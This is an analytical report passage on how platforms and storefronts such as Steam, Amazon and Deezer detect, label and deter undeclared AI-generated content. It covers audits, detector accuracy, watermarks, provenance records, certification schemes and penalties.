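Researchers can test how often platforms label undeclared AI content by uploading AI files they made themselves. The publication Indicator tested five social networks this way in 2025, and they correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts, about a third. It repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

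| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator's 2026 audit | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The platforms may have improved between the two audits, but they also tested different files. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that Meta didn't seem to be adding standard provenance data to its own AI images. The later audit was small, with only eight uploads to YouTube.

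Both audits probably overstate how well platforms would do against someone trying to hide AI use. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files still carried machine-readable signs of their origin. Someone hiding AI use could remove many of these, sometimes without any extra effort. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. A picture saved from a social network and pasted into a game may therefore reach a storefront with little evidence of how it was made.

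Test uploads show whether a platform detects undeclared AI content, but they don't measure how often creators fail to declare it. For that, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that used AI agents to publish content. Fewer than half of the posts disclosed AI. Creators had labelled 30% of posts and mentioned AI in the captions of 12%, while TikTok itself had labelled 1%. These accounts resemble bulk uploaders on a storefront more than surveyed novelists do, although TikTok users don't pay for each post.

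### Late notices and careful wording on Steam

The best evidence about compliance on Steam is fragwyz's finding that 22% of higher-earning labelled games gained the AI notice only after release. Players could buy *Crime Scene Cleaner* for 20 months before its notice appeared.

Some of these developers had done nothing wrong. The census includes games released before Valve had a disclosure form, and a developer may also add AI content in an update. GaugeDB lists 464 games released before 2024 that now carry the notice, which their developers must have added after release.

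But late notices clustered around Valve's January 2026 rewrite of the rule, and many of these developers had probably been breaking the old version, whether or not they realised it. The new rule was mostly narrower, so a game that needed a notice under it would usually have needed one before. Some developers may have overlooked uses such as translation and marketing images until the new form spelled them out. Others may have known and decided that staying silent had become too risky.

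The 22% counts only developers who eventually declared their AI use, not those still hiding it, so it isn't a concealment rate. It also covers only commercially successful games, and the rate among the thousands that hardly sold could be higher or lower. Still, the cluster suggests that clearer instructions can prompt some missing declarations without a detector.

Developers can also comply with disclosure rules while playing down their AI use. In fragwyz's comparison of notices, 59% of successful games used minimising words such as "assist", "auxiliary" or "supplementary", compared with 41% of unsuccessful ones. Successful games also had longer notices, which leave more room for such words. Only 13% of them had a notice of ten words or fewer, compared with 35% of unsuccessful games.

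A minimising word such as "supplementary" can be accurate. If a model translated the menus and people made everything else, a developer who left the word out would lead buyers to overestimate the use of AI. Notices are more useful when players can check them or act on them. One notice in the sample said that the AI voice lines were off by default, so players could learn what AI was used for and that they didn't have to hear it. Another common wording was that generative AI "may have been used", which protects the company if somebody later finds an AI image but gives buyers almost no information.

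The 18-point difference doesn't show which kind of wording is more common. Larger studios probably do use AI for smaller parts of their games, but they also have more sales to protect and staff to draft the notice. Somebody would have to compare the notices with the studios' production records to tell whether they are accurate or worded to protect sales. Reassuring wording may not work. Chen (2026), in *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews*, a short piece on a minor news site, says that phrases such as "AI assisted and reviewed" often deepen players' concerns.

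### Cases that came to light

A former lead writer at the studio Saber Interactive said publicly that the company had replaced her with ChatGPT midway through the development of *Rideshare Stimulator*. She also pointed out that the game had no AI notice on Steam, according to GamesRadar+'s *Saber Interactive "replaced me with ChatGPT midway through development"*. GamesRadar+'s *Saber finally adds AI disclosure to Rideshare Stimulator* reported that Saber later added a notice, while its chief executive argued with her in public. The late notice supports her complaint about disclosure, but not necessarily her account of why she lost the job. The visible consequences for Saber were a public dispute and a notice the game would have had anyway.

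In another case, GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reported that buyers requested refunds and left negative reviews after the developers of *Big Walk* admitted using generative AI, and that the developers worried they were part of the problem. Those players had already paid, so their reaction includes disappointment at learning about the AI afterwards. An early notice might have lost the developers some sales but spared them some of this anger.

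Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. They also describe an author known as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or at most about 250 per book on average. A single exposure can do far less damage to an author like this, who can drop one pen name and keep publishing under the others, than to an author with one novel and a major publisher.

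Cases like these show the damage exposure can do, but they are poor evidence of how common concealment is, because they leave out everyone who hid their AI use successfully. A case becomes public only if somebody notices a fault, runs an analysis or leaves the company with a grievance, and a journalist then finds the story worth reporting. Journalists are far more likely to cover well-known studios and publishers than the maker of a $3 game.

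### How readers form suspicions without a label

Amazon's customers see no declarations, so some try to work out whether AI wrote a book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers, collected in early 2026. In 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, the reviewer accused the author of using AI. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and 0.8% for American history books.

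Some readers had concrete evidence. Reviewers of one gardening guide said that its author didn't exist and that photographs showed the wrong plants. Others found AI-made pictures in a colouring book. But of the 36 accusations whose main evidence the study could classify, only seven rested on visible AI output or a seemingly invented author. Eight relied on prose style, such as frequent dashes, and seven on shallow content. Another seven gave no evidence.

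Two accusations of AI use were certainly wrong if taken literally, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote that "most of this book is either AI generated", and another compared the text to something copied from ChatGPT. These readers seem to have used "AI" to mean writing they found formulaic.

How often readers blamed AI for a book's faults also depended on its subject. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was about a non-technical subject. Someone who writes a shallow book about AI is therefore more likely to be suspected of using it than someone who writes a shallow history book, although books about AI may also contain more AI text.

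Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than books without accusations, with a median position of 5.5 compared with 7. The most frequently accused book still averaged 4.1 stars. But every book in the study was a bestseller, so an author whose sales collapsed after an accusation would not appear in it. The sample also favoured critical reviews that other customers had voted helpful, so the 4.4% describes the criticism shoppers are most likely to see, not how often readers in general suspect AI.

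An author who did write the book will find it hard to disprove an accusation of using AI. Vice reported that reviewers on Steam accused the developer of *Shrine's Legacy* of using AI, and that the developer faced demands for proof and posted pictures of the game's code. Those pictures can't show whether a person drew the characters. A label might reduce such suspicion if buyers trusted creators to declare AI use honestly, but Steam already had labels when those reviewers made the accusation.

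Suspicion is more reliable when several readers independently point to specific faults. In the Amazon sample, eight books drew at least two accusations, and reviewers of four of those books cited evidence such as AI images or an invented author. A storefront could use repeated, specific accusations to choose which books to investigate. If it acted on single accusations, it would also investigate some authors who had only written dull prose.

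### Who conceals

Careless makers have the most AI use to hide. Reimers and Waldfogel found that inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had attracted few readers, were more likely to adopt AI. But many careless makers don't bother to hide it. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* describes a $100 visual novel whose developer disclosed that AI generated all its images. A developer who expects few sales, or hopes for a handful of careless buyers, loses little by declaring AI use.

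Established creators also use AI, and they have more to lose. In a revised version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel report that previously active authors now release more books while their output without AI has stayed stable, so the increase comes from books with AI text. Of BookBub's respondents, 72% had published their first book before 2020, so beginners do not account for most of the nondisclosure in that survey. On Steam, Chen reports that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to carry an AI notice, which may mean that their developers use less AI or that they hide more of it.

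Established developers and those whose games hardly sell probably both conceal AI use. The documented cases on Steam point to established developers, but their games have also been examined more closely, because fragwyz dated disclosure notices only for games with significant revenue and journalists concentrate on known names.

Concealment by careful makers raises the average value of unlabelled work, while concealment by careless makers lowers it. In the earlier example of 25 careful and 75 careless makers, buyers valued careful work at 10 and careless work at 2. Ten careful makers and 60 careless ones used AI. The table shows what happens if all ten careful users conceal their AI use, if half of the careless users do, or both.

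| Who conceals | Unlabelled: careful / careless | Value of unlabelled work | Value of labelled work | Unlabelled works that used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 / 15 | 6 | 3.1 | 0% |
| 30 careless makers | 15 / 45 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 careful makers | 25 / 15 | 7 | 2 | 25% |
| Both groups | 25 / 45 | 4.9 | 2 | 57% |

If careful makers conceal their AI use, unlabelled work becomes better on average, and buyers who care only about quality are right to trust it more. Buyers who want human-made work are worse off, because a quarter of the unlabelled work was made with AI. The labelled group also loses all its careful makers, so the next careful maker who declares AI use is paid 2 for work worth 10.

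## Checking the file: detectors, watermarks and provenance records

Creators have less reason to conceal AI use if the storefront is likely to catch them. A storefront can check an uploaded file in three ways. It can run a detector, which estimates from the content whether a model made it. It can also look for a watermark, which is a hidden signal that the generator adds, or a provenance record, which is a signed history attached to the file.

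### How detectors score a file

Most text detectors learn from large collections of human and AI writing. Pangram, the detector behind the estimates of AI text in Amazon's ebooks, splits a long text into segments and estimates the probability that AI wrote each one. It then combines these probabilities into an overall score and a label (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). General-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini can now also detect AI writing when asked who wrote a text.

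Image detectors look for patterns too faint for people to see. The detector in *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours, then shrinks the picture and enlarges it again to measure the detail lost. It also compares the colour channels and measures how the picture's fine and coarse patterns are distributed. A neural network uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the picture is AI-generated, and the detector labels it AI-generated if that probability is above 50%.

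Many music generators build a song by expanding a compressed version of the sound, which leaves regular peaks at high frequencies. Listeners rarely hear these peaks, but software can find them. The peaks also differ between generators, so a detector can sometimes identify which one made a track.

In each medium, a detector's score measures how closely a file resembles earlier AI output. The score is evidence of how someone made the file, but it doesn't record the process.

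### How accurate detectors are

Detectors have become very accurate on prose that a model wrote from start to finish. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram with several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the results do little to promote its product, since general-purpose models did about as well.

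That result partly vindicates the literary magazine *Granta*, which critics mocked in May 2026 for asking Claude whether AI had written a story. The accusation against the author failed, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues concluded that *Granta* had tried this method only a few months too early.

Image detectors are much less reliable. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on pictures from 26 recent generators, and most did no better than chance because they classified nearly every picture as real. Their own detector, trained on samples from the same generators, was right 88.5% of the time. It still flagged about 10% of the real pictures as AI-generated, which would be far too many for a storefront that punishes people based on the results.

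Detectors also become outdated quickly. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) tested five detectors trained on human art and pictures from two older generators. The best was 99.7% accurate on those generators, but the five missed between 43% and 58% of pictures from a newer one. On average, they caught 76% of its imitations of Japanese woodblock prints but only 34% of its realistic paintings. A creator could therefore evade such a detector unintentionally, just by using a recent tool. The detectors wrongly flagged fairly little human art, between 0.2% and 8.2%.

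Photographs are hard to check for a different reason. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on AI-generated and AI-edited images that had circulated online, and found that they often missed small edits. One such edit removed two parked vehicles to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared. The best detector caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs. The collection left out stylised artwork, so the results are more relevant to a stock-photo site than to a games storefront.

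Music detectors that are almost perfect on familiar music can fail on unfamiliar music. Researchers at the streaming service Deezer reported 99.8% accuracy in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), but warned that a good test score was not enough. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem in *MUSEBENCH*, which tested detectors on 8,672 human tracks uploaded before 2010. The best detector, a method published by Deezer's researchers, wrongly flagged 5.6% of them as AI-generated. The next best flagged about 20%, and most of the others more than 40%, although several had made almost no mistakes on music like their training data.

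### Edited and mixed work

Detectors perform worst on the cases that are also hardest to define in disclosure rules. Amazon doesn't require disclosure from authors who write a book themselves and use AI to refine it. Six leading models tested by Desai and colleagues classed such prose as AI-written 77% to 81% of the time. That label would be correct in that AI was involved, but an author who had followed Amazon's rule could be accused of breaking it.

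Studies disagree about how often detectors flag light AI editing. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after a light AI edit, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the best of six detectors caught only 13% of passages with minor AI polishing and 65% of those with major polishing. The studies used different detectors, and "light" can mean changing a few words or smoothing every sentence.

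*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that Pangram sometimes classified the same sentences differently when the text around them changed. Pangram also rated a published article 93% human, although the article openly included many passages by ChatGPT. These few trials can't establish an error rate, but they show why it is risky to treat a detector's result for a single passage as proof.

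Songs that mix human and AI parts cause a similar problem. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) used 150 songs to imitate such mixtures. When the backing music was artificial and the singer was real, a standard detector classed at least 97% of the songs as fully AI-generated. When only the voice was artificial, it flagged 12% to 89% of them, depending on how loud the voice was. Such a detector would nearly always give a song with a real singer and AI backing the same label as a song generated entirely from one prompt.

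### When a flag is likely to be right

Suppose a storefront has 10,000 works with no AI declaration and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI works and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 2,000 of the works are AI-generated, the detector catches 1,800 and wrongly flags 80 of the 8,000 human works, so about 96% of its 1,880 flags are correct. If only 200 are AI-generated, it catches 180 and wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 human works, so only about 65% of its 278 flags are correct.

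The detector performs equally well in both cases, but the second storefront has fewer sellers hiding their use of AI, perhaps because its disclosure rule works well. When a disclosure rule reduces concealment, each accusation based on the detector is therefore less likely to be correct.

The table applies the same calculation to some of the test results above.

| Detector | AI works caught | Human works flagged | Flags that are right, 2,000 concealed | Flags that are right, 200 concealed |
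|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, fully AI text | 97% | 0.01% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Best art detector, newer generator | 57% | 0.2% | 99% | 86% |
| Best detector for online photographs | 60% | 1.6% | 91% | 44% |
| Retrained image detector, 26 generators | 87% | 10% | 68% | 15% |

In the second case, a storefront that automatically removed every flagged work would punish 98 honest creators to catch 180 who hid their use of AI. With the retrained image detector, it would punish about 1,000 honest creators to catch 175. Automatic penalties might be defensible for books written entirely by a model, where false alarms are very rare, but not for game art.

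Checking the 278 flagged works with a second detector would leave about 162 AI works and one human work flagged, if that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. But detectors often fail on the same files. Yu and colleagues found that at least three-quarters of their detectors classified the same 37% of AI images as real. If two detectors also share false alarms, the second may not clear the human works that the first wrongly flagged.

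A safer policy is to have a person review flagged works before any penalty. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) recommends this for music because a false accusation can do lasting financial and reputational harm. General-purpose models can help the reviewer by quoting the passages behind their verdicts, but their reasons can mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before modern AI as proof that a human wrote the text. Desai and colleagues found that when it did this for AI prose based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

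Review would catch fewer concealers than automatic removal, but it might still deter them. In the worked example from Wu and colleagues' model, a 36% chance of losing all revenue was enough to end concealment. If a detector flagged 90% of AI works and reviewers could confirm only half of those flags, a concealer would still face a 45% chance of getting caught.

### How Deezer detects and tags AI music

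Deezer runs its own detector on incoming music, so its AI label doesn't depend on creators' honesty. It began using the detector in January 2025 and tagging albums for listeners that June. By April 2026, about 44% of the music arriving each day was fully AI-generated, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported that about 90,000 such tracks arrived each day in June and made up more than half of uploads on peak days. The October figures were similar.

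AI tracks receive only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically use software to play tracks and collect the royalties. With a 3% share of streams and an 85% fraud rate, genuine listening to AI music would make up less than 0.5% of all streams.

Deezer leaves tracks it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It doesn't pay for fraudulent streams, but an AI track with real listeners can still earn royalties. In July 2026, the company announced that it would also take down AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months. These penalties depend partly on how people use a track, so wrongly flagging a musician's work as AI-generated doesn't alone stop them from earning royalties, although they could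 lose listeners.

Deezer says AI tracks get little listening because it doesn't recommend them. That is plausible, but many of the tracks exist only to collect fraudulent royalties and might never have attracted an audience. Some AI music does reach listeners on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of music streaming users thought they had none.

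Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 human tracks, that would mean fewer than nine false flags, compared with about 5,000 at the 5.6% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the published method on older music. They trained their own copy of the method and tested it on ten-second clips, so Deezer's current system may do much better. Deezer also reduces errors by tagging whole albums instead of single tracks, but this makes the tag less precise when an album mixes human and AI tracks.

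False flags are about to do musicians more harm. Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks, albums and the related artists from search results. A musician with a false tag could then disappear from some listeners' searches.

The switch won't cover music made with some AI assistance, which Deezer's chief executive said was harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). Yet 80% of people in Deezer's survey wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and Deezer can reliably label only the AI-generated kind.

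### Watermarks

With a watermark, the generator marks its own output, so the storefront doesn't have to guess. In one common method for text, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding words to split its vocabulary into two halves before choosing each new word, then slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but somebody with the key can reconstruct the halves and count how many words came from the favoured one.

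In ordinary writing, about 100 words in a 200-word passage would come from the favoured half. The probability of 140 or more by chance is below one in ten million. In a 20-word passage, the same proportion is 14 words, and 14 or more occur by chance about 6% of the time. A watermark can therefore identify a chapter much more reliably than a line of dialogue.

To watermark an image or sound file, the generator makes tiny changes throughout it that a matching program can recognise. Google's SynthID marks pictures this way, and Google has let people check for the mark in its Gemini app since November 2025. But a checker for one company's watermark usually can't read another's, so a storefront would need access to a checker for every major generator. A company that keeps its key secret may not provide one.

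A watermark is strong evidence that a model produced or altered at least part of a file, but it doesn't show how much. In one case that Yu and colleagues collected, investigators had found an invisible watermark in a picture of somebody arriving at a hospital, and the post said that AI had enhanced the picture. The watermark alone wouldn't have shown whether a model had sharpened a real photograph or invented the scene.

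A missing watermark doesn't show that a person made the file. The generator may not add one, even where the law requires it, and people who run an open model on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off. Ordinary editing and file conversion can also weaken a watermark until it is unreadable, and some people remove watermarks on purpose. A storefront that treated unmarked files as human-made would reward the people who worked hardest to hide their AI use.

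### Content Credentials

A provenance record can show more than whether a model was involved. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The coalition calls its records Content Credentials.

Suppose an artist asks an image generator for a picture of a castle. The generator writes a record stating that a model created the picture and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the picture. It then signs the record and the hash with a private key, and a certificate identifies the company that holds the key.

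Next, the artist repaints the towers in an editing program that supports the standard. The program keeps the first record and adds its own, which lists the edits and contains a new hash and signature. Each later program can add a record in the same way.

Anyone with a checking tool can recalculate the hash and verify the signatures. If the hash matches and the certificate comes from a trusted issuer, the file hasn't changed since the last signature, and the named program signed that history. If somebody has altered the picture without updating the record, the check fails.

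The record covers only what happened in the programs that signed it. If an artist copies the AI castle by hand onto a blank canvas, the record begins with the blank canvas. It also lists actions without measuring the effort behind them, so forty hours of repainting and a quick colour change could both appear as edits to an AI image. A buyer who values human work would learn little about how much of it went into the picture.

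Adobe Photoshop can create these records, OpenAI attaches them to images from ChatGPT, and Leica, Sony and Nikon have built them into some cameras. LinkedIn and TikTok read the records to label some posts. But Rijsbosch and colleagues' tests on social networks showed that records often disappear as files move around. The disclosure rules at Steam, Kickstarter, itch.io and Amazon rely on creators' answers rather than Content Credentials.

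Since most human artists don't attach these records either, a storefront can't treat a missing one as a sign of concealment. The records are more useful to honest creators who want to back up a declaration. In the castle example, the file's history would show whether the artist began with an AI sketch.

### A game with thousands of assets

Suppose a game contains 5,000 pictures, sounds and pieces of text, all made by people. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work would flag about 50 of them. If one flag were enough to accuse the developer, almost every developer of a large game would be accused. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about 39% of such games would have at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent.

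The storefront could instead count flags and investigate games with unusually many. But false flags probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one of an artist's paintings may also flag the rest. Some human-made games would then have hundreds of false flags while others had none.

Reporting the results by type of asset would help. If the detector flags 50 of a game's 60 portraits but hardly any of its landscapes, a reviewer can ask the developer about the portraits. The storefront would need separate detectors for pictures, voices and music, and many menu items would be too short for a text detector to classify.

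A watermark in one portrait is better evidence than a detector's score, but it doesn't prove that the developer broke Steam's disclosure rule. The rule covers only content that players consume, and the portrait may be a placeholder they never see. Content Credentials are often missing from a finished game because game engines convert pictures and sounds into their own formats. A reviewer would have to ask for the original files, which a developer who bought textures from an asset shop might not have.

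### A novel

A detector that checks a 90,000-word novel in 300-word passages makes 300 checks. At a false-positive rate of 1% per passage, it would flag about three passages in a novel with no AI text. A single score for the whole book avoids these false flags but can hide AI text, because a novel with one AI-written chapter of 4,500 words could still score 95% human.

Checking the whole book also costs more. At Pangram's standard price of 5 cents per 100 words, a 1,000-word preview costs 50 cents to check and the full novel costs $45. A storefront as large as Amazon could presumably negotiate a lower price.

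Newer tools measure the amount of AI editing instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity. Light edits to 90% of a book (intensity 0.1) give the same total as heavy edits to 10% of it (intensity 0.9). The total alone therefore can't distinguish a polished manuscript from one with several AI-written chapters, but a map of the word scores shows the difference.

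Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The leading models correctly identified who had the ideas in about 90% of cases, but this is of limited use to Amazon, because its rule exempts brainstorming.

A watermark could help identify a long AI passage, although the signal would fade as the author rewrote the passage. A provenance record might show when somebody created or exported the manuscript, but text usually loses that record when an author pastes it into a new document.

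Amazon's rule depends on who wrote the first version, so it could apply to one chapter but not to another that is almost identical. Amazon might have to see earlier drafts to tell them apart.

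## Checking the creator: audits, certificates and legal duties

A storefront could ask for drafts and other evidence of how a creator made a work, audit a sample of creators, or accept a certificate from another organisation, instead of relying on the finished file. Governments have also begun to require AI labels, but most of the new duties fall on AI companies rather than people who sell games or books.

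### Evidence of how a work was made

Creators can offer several kinds of evidence. The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements.

| Evidence | Cost to an honest small creator | How easily a dishonest creator could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and sketches | Almost nothing, if the creator kept them | Easily, because a model can write a rough "earlier" version of a finished text in minutes |
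| Layered image files | Almost nothing for digital painters, but impossible for some other artists | Fairly easily, by splitting a flat picture into layers or tracing over it |
| Version history | Nothing, if one program saved all the work | With some planning, by having an AI agent type and revise the text over several weeks |
| Recordings of work sessions | High, in storage, effort and lost privacy | Hard for hundreds of hours, easier for short clips |
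| Contracts and payment records | Low for a studio that hires people, but solo creators have none | Documents are easy to fake, but people who can confirm them are not |
| Sworn statement | A few minutes, plus any notary's fee | Very easily |
| Spot audit with an interview | Several hours, but only for those selected | Harder, because the creator can't predict the questions |

Even genuine evidence can prove less than it seems to. A contract can show that a studio paid an illustrator without proving that the illustrator painted the pictures by hand. A screen recording may not show that the artist is looking at an AI image on a second computer.

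A storefront could make evidence harder to fake by having creators upload a hash of their working files each week, the same kind of short code that provenance records use. If an auditor later asked for the files, the hashes would show that they existed when the hashes were uploaded. A creator who decided to lie only after finishing the work could no longer invent the drafts, but one who had planned the deception from the start still could.

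An auditor can also ask for new evidence, such as having an illustrator change a character's pose during a video call or a novelist explain why a scene moved to a later chapter. These tests favour confident speakers, since a nervous author may explain their own book badly. Many honest creators threw away their drafts before anybody asked for them, so missing files should lead to more questions rather than an automatic penalty.

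### What a random audit can deter

Developers released 17,243 unlabelled games on Steam in 2026, up to 1 December. Auditing one in 50 would have meant about 345 audits, or roughly a year's work for one full-time reviewer at five hours per audit. If each audit took an honest developer six hours, honest developers would spend an average of about seven minutes per unlabelled game, counting those not audited.

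The difficulty is the size of the penalty. Suppose a false declaration gains a creator $1,000, the storefront audits one listing in 50, and an audit always discovers the lie. A creator who lies has a 2% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $50,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. The general rule is:

penalty > gain ÷ (chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the lie)

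If audits catch only half of the lies, the penalty must exceed $100,000. Large penalties also make mistakes expensive for honest developers. If audits wrongly condemned 1% of them, three or four of the 345 could face a $50,000 penalty.

A storefront can lower the necessary penalty by choosing whom to audit. In the earlier example of 10,000 undeclared works, 200 of them AI-generated, a detector flagged 278 works. Auditing all 278 would take only 78 more audits than randomly checking one work in 50, but it would cover 90% of the AI-generated works instead of about 2%.

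| Works audited | Chance that an audit finds the lie | Chance of getting caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50, at random | 100% | 2% | $50,000 |
| One in 50, at random | 50% | 1% | $100,000 |
| All works the detector flags | 100% | 90% | $1,111 |
| All works the detector flags | 50% | 45% | $2,222 |

Creators who learn to evade the detector would face no audits under the second policy, so a storefront would still need some random ones.

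### Penalties for sellers with little money

If a student who sells a $3 game has only $500, a $50,000 fine deters them no more than a $500 fine. Storefronts have other ways to deter false declarations.

A storefront could deter lying by holding back income. Suppose a game earns $4,000 in its first six months, $1,000 of it because the developer hid their AI use. If the storefront held the money until then and kept all of it after discovering a lie, any chance of discovery above 25% would make lying unprofitable. Auditing one game in 50 at random gives at most a 2% chance, but auditing flagged games could reach the threshold. A deposit paid in advance works the same way and protects the storefront even if the game never sells. Both measures hurt honest creators who have no savings, and a deposit could stop some of them from publishing.

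Account bans work best against sellers with many listings. If a storefront randomly checks one listing in 50, it has a 45% chance of checking at least one of a seller's 30 falsely declared listings. If each false declaration gains the seller $1,000 and one discovery closes the whole account, the ban must cost the seller about $66,000, or $2,200 per listing, to deter them. But the seller can avoid losing every listing at once by spreading them across 30 accounts, unless the storefront verifies who owns each account. A ban also does little to deter a newcomer with one game and no plans for another.

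A publisher usually has more money than its authors or developers, and it can ask for drafts before signing a contract. If publishers shared liability for false declarations, the storefront would have a party able to check the work and pay when a declaration is false. Publishers might respond by avoiding unknown creators, whose claims are harder to verify. The rule would also not cover self-published books and games, where much of the careless work appears.

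### Certificates of human authorship

In January 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began letting its members mark their books "Human Authored". In early 2026, it opened the scheme to non-members whose books are published in the United States. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, people must have written all but a trivial amount of the text. Authors can use a spelling checker or have AI make the index, but they can't have AI rewrite full sentences.

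The boundary is less clear for planning. In its announcement of the wider launch, the Authors Guild said that using AI for brainstorming or outlining doesn't disqualify a book. The FAQ allows this only at a very high level and treats AI-developed characters and plots as against the spirit of the scheme. Two honest authors could therefore reach different decisions about the same book.

Nobody at the Guild checks the manuscript before issuing the mark. Authors sign a licence agreement promising that the book qualifies, and non-members pay $10 per title and prove their identity through an outside company. Each book gets a number in a public database. A false claim breaches the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and it may also be consumer fraud. The Guild says it will ask retailers to take down offending books and may sue for damages.

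The Authors Guild rejects the criticism that this is just an honour system. It argues that authors make similar promises in every publishing contract, and that publishers rely on them without checking each one. But a publisher knows the author and can cancel the book, as Hachette did with *Shy Girl*. A reader who has paid $5 for an ebook has much less power and depends on the Guild to act.

The Guild may not be able to sue often, because it expects enforcement costs that can easily reach six figures, and 10,000 paid registrations would raise only $100,000. Its identity checks and its limit of ten titles a year probably protect better against bulk publishing. The author known as "Coral Hart", who reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year, would have needed more than 20 verified people to certify them all, however many pen names she used. The limit doesn't stop someone from falsely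 certifying a single book.

The Guild also says in its FAQ that it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. The tests of Pangram and Gemini showed that this is now too pessimistic for books written entirely by a model. The Guild could run certified books through a detector and ask for drafts of any that are flagged. Books edited by AI would still be hard to check, and they are the most likely to fall near the Guild's limit.

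According to the Authors Guild, members had certified "thousands of books" by the time of the wider launch. Amazon was adding more than 300,000 ebooks a month in late 2025, so a missing mark is almost no evidence of how a book was written.

Britain's Society of Authors runs a parallel scheme, the company Books By People offers an "Organic Literature" stamp, and several start-ups have similar logos, according to AI CERTs' *Why Content Authenticity Standards Matter for Human-Written Books*, which is a weak source. Readers who can't tell which logos involve real checks may trust them all equally, and a careful certifier would then gain little from its extra work.

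### Why certificates change the incentive to lie

A disclosure rule requires creators to report that they used AI, even though this may reduce their sales. A certificate for work made without AI may increase sales, so creators who qualify have a reason to apply, and AI users can stay silent without lying. The certifier needs to check only applicants, and it can require them to keep drafts or accept audits in return for the mark.

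Authors now have a reason to lie on the application instead. If the mark brings an author 200 extra sales at $3 each, a false certificate brings in $600 and costs $10. The same audit arithmetic applies, but the certifier has thousands of books to check instead of millions, so it can check a much larger share. If audits always found the lie, auditing one certified book in five would lower the penalty needed to deter lying to $3,000.

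The burden of proof falls on people who did not create the problem. The Guild acknowledges in its FAQ the complaint that labelling human books is backwards, and it also campaigns for compulsory labels on AI-generated ones. The mark doesn't guarantee quality either, since a novel written without AI can still be dull.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. This duty began on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market. The article also requires "deployers", meaning people and businesses that use AI professionally, to label deep fakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

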